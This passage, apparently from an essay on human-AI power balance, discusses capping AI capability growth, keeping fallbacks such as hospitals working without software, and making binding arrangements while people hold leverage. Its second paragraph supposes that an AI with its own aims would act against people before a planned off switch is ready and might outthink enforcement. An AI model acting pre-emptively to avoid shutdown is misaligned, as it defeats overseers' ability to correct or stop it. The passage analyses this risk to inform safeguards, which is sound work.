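Slowing the shift would also help, because large, rapid changes break Powell's bargains. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities and measuring them better. A cap helps only if people use the extra time to rebuild fallbacks, and a slow enough shift brings back the problem of small concessions that never provoke a response. People could address this by deciding in advance which losses should stop further adoption, such as a hospital failing a drill without its software.

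*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* concludes that binding arrangements are most likely to work if people make them while they still have leverage. Their terms reflect each side's bargaining power at the time, and a later AI may be able to outthink whatever enforces them. The transition also needs care. If officials announce a reliable off switch three years before it is ready, an AI with aims of its own has reason to act during those three years rather than wait. A fallback for the hospital carries less of this risk, because it lets people stop relying on the AI without threatening to shut it down.
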